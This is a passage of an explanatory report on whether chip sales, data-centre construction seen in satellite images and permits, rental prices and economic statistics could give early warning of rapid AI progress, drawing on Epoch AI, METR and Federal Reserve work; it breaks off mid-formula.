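# What computing, investment and economic data can reveal about an approaching AI transition

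## The question, and what makes a signal useful

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a crunch period is a short time around the arrival of human-level AI when people would face much of the danger and make many of the important decisions. People who expect one generally also expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Companies and statistical agencies already publish a lot of data that might help show whether such a period is close, including chip sales, data centre construction, share prices and job figures. But they publish nearly all of it for other reasons, and an ordinary investment boom would move many of the same numbers, so it is unclear whether anyone watching them would get a warning in time, or at all.

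### Why some people expect a crunch

The usual argument is that automating AI research and development (R&D) could create a feedback loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describe this loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). As AI systems take over more of the research work, a company in effect gains a much larger research staff. That staff builds better AI systems, which enlarge the staff again. If the loop gathers speed, advances that would have taken years could take months or less, which they call an "intelligence explosion". Better hardware has to wait for factories to make it, but a better training method can be used in research almost at once, so the loop could run quickly on chips the company already has.

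Whether AI progress would accelerate depends on what Chan and colleagues call r, the returns to research effort. It measures how fast the automated workforce grows relative to the difficulty of finding the next improvement. If r is below 1, progress fades. At exactly 1 progress holds its pace, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as r stays there. The central estimates they cite run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. They calculate that, with r at those levels and no other constraints, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks. They acknowledge that the absence of other constraints is a large assumption, since experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a big training run can take three months or more however good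 the researchers are.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of whether AI will soon do AI research on its own from the question of whether progress will then run away. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up to roughly double its past pace, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. This estimate made Davidson much more confident that full automation is near, but only moderately more confident that runaway progress would follow. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, drew a stronger conclusion from the same estimate, and all now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

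Many informed people don't expect this. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, the host, Rob Wiblin, said forecasts of AI's peak effect on growth ranged from an extra 0.3 percentage points to an economy growing by more than 1,000% a year. His guest, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, attributed the gap to which period of history people look at. One camp looks at the past 100 to 150 years, when growth in the richest economies stayed near 2% even as electricity, television and computers arrived. The other looks at the past 10,000 years, over which growth became many times faster. Each camp can also explain why it thinks the other is wrong, which may be why years of argument have persuaded so few people, and early evidence might persuade more.

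### Who would know

The essay *Slowing AI* lists ways in which the last stretch before very powerful AI might differ from the years before: governments may try to act, companies may be more willing to make sacrifices for safety, and researchers may be able to see what the critical models will look like. It adds that many of these differences depend on whether the people involved realise that very powerful AI is close.

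Staff at the leading AI companies would probably be the first to know that a transition was approaching, because companies use new systems internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could substantially automate research without outsiders seeing it. They also find that current reporting requirements either miss the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. Even invited outsiders cannot always share what they learn. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

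A government without that kind of access has to rely on what it can count from outside, as does everyone else. That could become harder if companies start keeping their best models to themselves for a research advantage, which two researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) named as a milestone that would change their minds. This would be a warning sign, but it would also hide several others from the public.

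### From chips to output

The signals make more sense as readings taken at different points along one chain:

chips → data centres → training and experiments → capability → deployment → revenue → jobs and output

Companies buy chips, install them in data centres, and use them to train models and to run the many smaller experiments that show what to train next. This work produces capability, meaning what a model can do. Companies then deploy the model to customers or use it for their own work (internal deployment). Customers pay for it, and if it is useful enough, firms change their hiring and produce more.

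The first links have their own units. Compute means computing power. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a training run's size, called its training compute, is the total number of FLOP it uses. Chips differ a great deal in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022. *AI scaling*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these quantities, reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e, or about 2.5 H100e per chip.

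Capacity and training compute are easy to confuse. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If a company gets a plausible 40% of that speed in practice, 30,000 H100s would need a little over three months to perform 10^26 FLOP. An outsider who can count the chips knows how much computation the company could do in that time, but not whether it used them for one large training run, thousands of experiments or answering customers' questions.

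Outsiders can see the two ends of the chain far better than the middle. At one end, chip makers report sales, and large data centres are hard to hide. At the other, company accounts show revenue, and official statistics show jobs and output. In the middle, AI companies train models and run experiments in private, and independent testers can usually measure a model's capability only after its release. Surveys cover customers' use of AI but not AI companies' internal use.

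Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, use a similar sequence in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They expect better and cheaper AI to come first, then wide investment and adoption, and then measurable gains in productivity and changes in jobs. They put investment after capability, whereas the chain above starts with chips. Both orders are right, because impressive models attract investment, which pays for chips for the next models. A surge in chip orders may therefore be a sign of more capable models to come, or just a response to products already on sale.

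A leading indicator moves before the change it is used to detect, a coincident indicator moves at the same time, and a lagging indicator moves afterwards. Soto and colleagues treat spending on data centre construction as a leading indicator of expected demand for computing, because data centres are built before servers are installed in them. Productivity is a lagging indicator, since the measured gains from earlier technologies of this kind came years after the investment. In July 2026, Soto and colleagues judged that the US data fitted a period of building, with no broad displacement of workers yet.

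Computing, investment and economic data are only loosely linked to AI capability. Better algorithms can raise capability without more chips, and some people think the most dangerous stage could begin and end inside a company before revenue or jobs had changed much.

### What makes a signal useful

The first consideration is lead time, which is how long before the crunch the thing being measured starts to change. The delay before publication reduces the warning this gives. If a series turns six months before the crunch and takes four months to collect and release, the real warning is two months, and a government still has to decide what to do. Cotra described people who fear an upheaval lasting anything from a week to five years. Quarterly statistics might be useful in a five-year upheaval but would be useless in one that lasted a week.

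A signal can give a false alarm, appearing when no crunch is near, or it can miss a crunch by failing to appear before it. False alarms are most likely when other causes can produce the same reading. For example, hiring of young programmers may fall because AI does their work, because interest rates rose, or because their employers hired too many people a few years earlier.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much false alarms matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a crunch will begin within two years. Suppose also that a signal, perhaps record spending on data centres, would appear 90% of the time if a crunch were near and 60% of the time if it were not. (The numbers are only for illustration.) In 1,000 situations like the present one, a crunch would be near in 100, and the signal would appear in 90 of those. It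 would also appear in 540 of the other 900. A crunch would therefore be near in 90 of the 630 situations where the signal appears, so seeing the signal raises the probability only from 10% to about 14%.

Compare a signal that misses half of all crunches but rarely appears without one, say 50% of the time against 5%. It turns up in 50 of the 100 crunch cases and in 45 of the other 900, and 50 out of 95 is about 53%. In general,

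odds after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if a crunch is near ÷ chance of the signal if not)

The odds start at 1 to 9 in both cases. The common signal multiplies them by 1.5 and the rare one by 10.

The absence of a signal is also evidence, but here the common signal is more informative than the rare one. If the common signal fails to appear, the probability of a crunch drops to under 3%, compared with between 5% and 6% if the rare one fails to appear. A collapse in data centre construction would therefore be fairly good evidence that a crunch is not coming, even though a boom in construction is only weak evidence that one is.

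Three weak signals that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would together raise a probability of 10% to about 27%, but only if they were independent of one another. Chip sales, company spending on buildings and equipment, and data centre construction can all rise because of a single wave of investment, in which case the three together provide hardly more evidence than one.

A harder problem with putting numbers on any of this is that nobody has ever observed a crunch period. Past booms and ordinary years give some idea of how often a signal appears when no crunch follows, but we can only guess how often it would appear before a real one.

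### How fast the clock is running

Whether a delay of three months is serious depends on how much AI changes in three months. The best-known yardstick is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and times them, estimating the times for the rest. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve for the chance of success:

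chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which that chance is exactly one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are closer to what a new hire would need than to what someone who already knows the project would need.

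METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The pace has since picked up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's 20 November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR needed new tasks because readings above 16 hours were unreliable on the old ones.

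The figure has serious critics. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This casts more doubt on the long historical trend than on the recent one, which covers horizons above 30 minutes.

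Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is messier than a benchmark. Naam compared time horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from models' scores on a broader capability index, with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's had grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolations implied. In METR's own update, models also do worse where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

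So 27 hours is a poor guide to what AI can do unaided in an office. The doubling time is still the best public measure of how fast AI is improving at the skills most relevant to AI research, though anyone who sides with Naam can reasonably use the older, slower rate to be cautious. The table shows how much the horizon grows in the time it takes to publish a statistic.

| Delay before publication | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
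|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |

METR's own measurements belong in the top row at best, since an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Many official economic statistics belong in lower rows. At the current rate, a figure with a six-month lag describes an economy in which the best public models could complete tasks only about a third as long as they can today.

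## Counting data centres and chips from outside

The largest data centres take a little under two years to go from empty land to working computers, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so land that a company clears today is a clue to the computing power it will have in 2028. Few other signals give that much notice. Companies also need permission from local governments before they can build, which creates public records of their plans.

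Outside observers can start from the data centres and estimate how many chips they hold, or start from chip makers' sales and trace who uses the chips. Epoch AI does both, and most of the public figures come from it. The two counts share some assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts would be.

### From a cleared field to a chip count

Epoch AI gets leads on data centre sites from company announcements, news stories, social media and other databases, and sometimes by luck, according to its *Methodology*. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, its researchers came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. For a site in Mississippi, they had read only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County. They searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled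 an Amazon site in Indiana.

From above, analysts can tell a data centre from a similar-looking warehouse by the cooling equipment on or around the building, the rows of backup generators and the electrical substation nearby. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to show cooling fans, but they are taken often enough to show when land was cleared and buildings went up. To count cooling units, Epoch AI buys sharper commercial images, ideally with pixels that each cover 30 centimetres or less on the ground.

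Air quality permits can help estimate a US data centre's peak power. Data centres normally need these permits because their backup generators usually burn diesel, and the paperwork lists the number and power of the generators. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, in which case the generators' combined capacity gives the site's peak power. This method is becoming less reliable because some of the largest sites now have far less backup than they would need to run entirely on generators.

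The cooling equipment is usually the best clue to a site's size. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and something has to remove it. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. Two formulas turn this into electrical power:

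IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power available to the computers. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lights and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence otherwise.

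Two more steps lead from power to computing capacity:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each server, and the IT overhead, set at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. The last number is how many 8-bit operations an H100 can do per second. It can do about half as many 16-bit operations, but Epoch AI believes most training runs for leading models now use 8 bits.

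Companies rarely announce which chips are in a building. Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For example, it infers that a Microsoft building that was running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

Epoch AI also estimates each site's cost at $38 billion per gigawatt (GW) of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. It applies the same rate whatever chips a site contains, so the cost estimates are just the power figures multiplied by a constant and aren't separate evidence.

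### Omaha and Abilene

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, Epoch AI puts the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the capacity in a different form, as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons a minute carries away 4,396 watts of heat:

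144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures are within 1% of each other. Both measure heat removal, so the computers' own power must be a little lower. With a peak PUE of 1.2, it would be between 175 and 210 MW.

Epoch AI has six sources on the power of Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle. Some are direct reports, and others are calculations from the cooling equipment or the chips. Their figures for the total power of each building range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI considers 147 MW the most trustworthy.

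This power estimate can be converted into a number of chips. If peak PUE is 1.4, 105 MW is left for the computers. The figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) imply that one Nvidia GB200 chip, with its share of the surrounding equipment, needs about 2,090 watts and is worth 2.53 H100e. A building full of them would hold about 50,000 chips, or 127,000 H100e. If the building's total power were 139 or 190 MW instead, it would hold about 120,000 or 164,000 H100e. The capacity that Epoch AI lists for Abilene has risen in steps of about this size, from 130,000 H100e in September 2025 to 250,000 that December.

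### How far off the estimates could be

The Omaha example overstates the method's accuracy. Based on specifications alone, a cooling unit's real capacity could be between half and double the prediction, depending on how its operator runs it. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. Its predictions were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere they were between 77% and 118% of reference figures. But it had adjusted the model using that reference data, so these comparisons probably understate the model's errors. A better guide is Epoch AI's estimate that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 500 MW, that range is about 360 to 700 MW.

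Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook some air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was obviously too high for a building of that size. A smaller error might have gone unnoticed. The cooling model doesn't apply to Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious outside fans, though one such data centre can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own Trainium chips.

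Company announcements are easier to add up, but they can be badly wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* checks Khazna's claims about a 100 MW data centre it is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024, Khazna correctly said that it had broken ground, and predicted that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the same April statement gave December 2026 as the date for finishing the first phase. A count based on the October announcement would have included the 100 MW more than a year too early.

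Permits can also understate how much equipment is on a site. The Federation reports that aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, although the company had permission for only 15. The Federation's analyst had previously worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study supports the use of images but is not an independent audit of Epoch AI's numbers.

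Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the database tracked 13 US sites, with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, when it launched in November 2025. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put the database's coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also uncertain. The gaps include many sites below 100 MW, sites in countries that publish few permits, and any sites that their owners have kept secret.

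Growing coverage can also be mistaken for new construction. The Epoch AI database held 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power in late November, far more than a year earlier. Tripling the coverage would have tripled the total even if nobody had built anything. Tracking the largest sites is a safer way to estimate growth, because researchers are least likely to miss them.

### The record holders

The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, as Epoch AI found in June 2026. These are some of the holders, with the newest figure added:

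| Date | Site | Owner | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

(SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.)

The trend has held since June. Extending it from 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 gives about 1.4 million in late November 2026, close to the estimate for Colossus 2.

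According to Epoch AI, IT power at the largest data centre has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3 times a year. Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster, at about 3.3 times a year, so computing per watt has risen by roughly 40% a year as better chips arrived.

Data centres take so long to build that some future capacity is already visible. Among the sites that Epoch AI was tracking in June 2026, the largest in January 2028 would be Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, with a projected 3.7 million H100e. The seven-month trend would require more than 5 million by then. The shortfall could be an early sign of a slowdown, or construction may simply not have started by June on the site that will be the largest. Images taken over the next year should show which explanation is right. Tracking construction this way is about as close to a proper leading indicator as any of the computing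 data come.

The record depends heavily on the choices of a few companies. A company with several medium-sized sites may have more total computing power than the company with the biggest building.

The figures for current capacity are also older than their publication dates suggest. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, gave Colossus 2 the same 946 MW as in August, when the latest satellite image of the site was from June. Later in November the figure was 1,246 MW, nearly a third higher. A delay of a few months matters little for tracking a building that takes two years to finish, but it matters more for estimating how much computing power a company has now, given how quickly METR's time horizons are growing.

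### Why power alone misleads

Power is the easiest thing to estimate from outside, but comparing sites by their megawatts can be misleading, as Cottier and Bye (2026) show in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a campus of nearly identical three-storey buildings at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Cottier and Bye exclude the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for buildings full of modern AI chips. Four buildings elsewhere on the campus had enough cooling for 286 MW of computers. Leaving out one building that was not yet running, and adjusting for reports that only about 76% of the server racks in the area are occupied, reduces the estimate of capacity in use to 170 MW.

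The evidence that a building was running came from vapour above some of the cooling towers, cars parked outside, and coloured ghost images around some of the fans. These ghost images can appear when the blades move between a satellite's recordings of each colour.

Cottier and Bye infer from Huawei's sales over time that the site has about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is worth about 0.76 H100e, compared with 2.5 for Nvidia's B200. The total is about 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

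The estimate for Colossus 2, also in Memphis, has firmer support, because SpaceX gave chip numbers in the documents for its share offering. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the first cluster there had about 110,000 GB200 chips, whose servers drew about 210 MW. Multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives 239 MW. The 121 cooling units visible at the time could have supported about 200 MW, which is reasonably close. By August the site had grown to this:

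| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e |
| H100e per MW | about 480 | about 1,180 |

Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of the computing capacity, so comparing the two by power would overstate Horinger's relative computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half. Power can also overstate a single site's growth. Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building, due in early 2028, to increase the campus's power by about 60% but its computing capacity by only about 35%.

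H100e are a better measure than megawatts, but they capture only a chip's peak speed at arithmetic. Inference (running a trained model to answer requests) often depends more on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, reducing its arithmetic speed to satisfy US export rules but keeping its memory very fast. It counts as only 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it may serve users better than an H100. H100e may also understate the growth of inference capacity across the industry. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

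### Starting from sales

The other count starts with the chip makers. Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type they sold from their reported revenue, their comments to investors, analysts' estimates and press reports. These numbers must be converted to H100e because chips differ in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, but their total computing power doubled.

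Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power chipmakers sell each quarter has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The two rates are compatible because the first covers 2023, when quarterly sales were growing about sixfold a year. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, growth in the stock will gradually slow to the same rate.

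Quarterly chip sales give earlier warning than the total stock of chips, because a change appears in sales before it makes much difference to the stock. So far sales show no acceleration. There are hints of further slowing, but Epoch AI says these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips reach its accounts. METR's time horizon, however, has started doubling about twice as fast as before. Someone tracking AI progress by chip sales would have missed this change, which is probably due in large part to better algorithms.

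Chips also take time to start running after they are sold. Epoch AI points out that a chip maker books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Installation then takes weeks or months more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if the typical delay was three months, or 12 million if it was six.

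### From owners to users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But they rent much of it out, and OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of what they use. Judging who is close to human-level AI requires knowing who uses the chips, and there is less evidence about that than about who owns them.

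OpenAI is the easiest case, because it disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before, and converts power into chips much as it would for a single building. This gives 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing and the price of renting chips gives 1.64 million. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

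The main figure for Anthropic in 2025 is an estimate of 1.4 GW from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. As a rival, OpenAI may have had reasons to skew the number, and it doesn't fit well with Anthropic's reported spending, which was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI (2026) is even less sure about Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, because their parent companies also use AI chips for other purposes, such as choosing which adverts to show.

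Despite this uncertainty, the leading developers clearly do not use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 20% to 30% of working AI chips at the end of 2025. The share was probably still under half with the labs inside Google and Meta included.

This means a leading developer can grow much faster than the total by renting chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power, grow it a third faster than everyone else, and have about 80% within five years. Until then, steady chip sales could hide a rapid build-up at the companies most likely to matter. After that, those companies could keep up the pace only if chipmakers produced far more chips,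 so a sudden jump in chip output would be much stronger evidence than it is today.

### Most research computing is not the final run

Governments and journalists tend to focus on the final training run, the one that produces a model the company releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate how much of a company's research computing goes to these runs. They took the research totals for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the documents for their share offerings, and used an earlier estimate for OpenAI. They then priced the two Chinese companies' final runs with this formula:

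cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves in practice. A run of 10^25 FLOP on Nvidia H800 chips, which peak at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP a second, would need about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation and cost about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu consider utilisation of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3, which means the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

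Final runs came to 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. Final runs would make up a larger share of operations performed than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. These figures cover just three companies, two of them small, but only a very large error would make final runs the majority.

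The rest of the computing goes to experiments, generating training data, and models that outsiders never see. If AI systems began doing most of a company's research, the extra computing would go to these uses. The company could run many more experiments without training a larger model, so someone watching only for record-breaking training runs would see nothing unusual.

### Prices as a sign of demand

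Prices can sometimes show a rush for computing power sooner than sales do. By May 2026, the cost of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI, which thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

Memory prices could also be an early sign of rising demand for AI chips. These chips need a lot of fast memory, which only a few companies make, and a new factory takes years to build. When orders surge, prices can therefore rise well before output does, and buyers notice the increase long before chip makers publish their quarterly accounts.

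Memory was a boom-and-bust business long before the current AI boom. Prices can also jump because manufacturers cut production after a bad year, or because phone and computer makers are stocking up. Prices and chip shipments rising together would be better evidence of strong demand than rising prices alone, since production cuts would reduce shipments. Even then, an outsider would learn only that somebody wants more AI computing.

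### Smuggled chips

Counts are least reliable for China, where part of the chip trade is hidden because of US export controls. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Smuggled chips account for about 452,000 of these, with a range of 193,500 to 1,345,000. A single news report of an alleged smuggling scheme raised ChinaTalk's central estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk would be surprised if the second estimate were accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

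Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China. They should still be in the world total, because Nvidia recorded their sale, and they make up only about 2% of that total. Smuggling therefore has little effect on estimates of how fast the world total is growing. It matters much more for judging how close a Chinese developer is to the leading American ones.

The computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad is an even larger unknown. ChinaTalk puts it at about a million H100e, more than they get from any other source. These chips may be in a visible data centre in Malaysia, with nothing on the outside to show that the user is Chinese.

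### Who is using a site, for what, and how well

The same is true of American sites. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of its computing capacity, about 276,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. No satellite image could have shown this transfer between two leading developers. The public knows about it only because the companies disclosed it, and Epoch AI notes that many such arrangements are secret.

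The purpose of a site is just as hard to see. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek wants the chips for inference and currently has no plans to train on them, according to people familiar with the plan, but from above the site could easily look like preparation for an enormous training run. A company can also divide a site between several jobs and change the division at any time.

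Chip counts also don't show how heavily the chips are used. Large AI data centres typically draw an average of 60% to 80% of their power capacity because of maintenance and idle time, according to Epoch AI. Thermal images may eventually help. The Federation of American Scientists points to a satellite launched in March 2026 that can detect heat in patches 3.5 metres across, which might be enough to tell a busy building from an idle one. But a chip gives off heat whether its work is useful or wasted, and a site might look almost the same from space if a company switched all of it from answering customers to automated AI research.

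## How better algorithms loosen the link between compute and capability

An outsider with an exact count of a company's chips and a log of everything it ran on them still couldn't say how capable its models would be. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, and companies often keep the best methods secret. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with less computation than outsiders had generally assumed.

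### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. It rises when researchers improve a model's design, its training procedure or its data. Analysts combine it with physical compute in a single quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples between 2026 and 2027. With 2026 as the base year, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2027 counts as 3 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. It should produce a model about as good as one trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026.

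Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it can grow much faster than either. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year. If the compute used in a company's training runs grew at that rate while efficiency rose sixfold a year, its effective compute would grow about 20-fold a year, but someone counting chips would see only the 3.3-fold growth.

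Researchers can measure the gain from a single technique by experiment. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a test of several well-known techniques on a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The test measured compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the model would need to do equally well without the technique. Three techniques that help models of any size had a combined gain of about 3.5. Josephson also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says that leading companies regularly find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and once in a while 10 times. Four gains of 1.2 times and one of 2 times would multiply to about 4 if they didn't overlap.

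### Threefold or sixfold a year

Outside analysts estimate the overall pace of algorithmic progress by comparing models from different years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known early estimate. It measured performance by how well models predicted text, and found that the compute needed to reach a given level fell to about a third of its previous level each year.

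Predicting text is only part of what people now want from AI, but broader tests wear out quickly. A test that is hard enough for today's models gives every old model a score near zero, and one that suited the old models gives every new one nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale:

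expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

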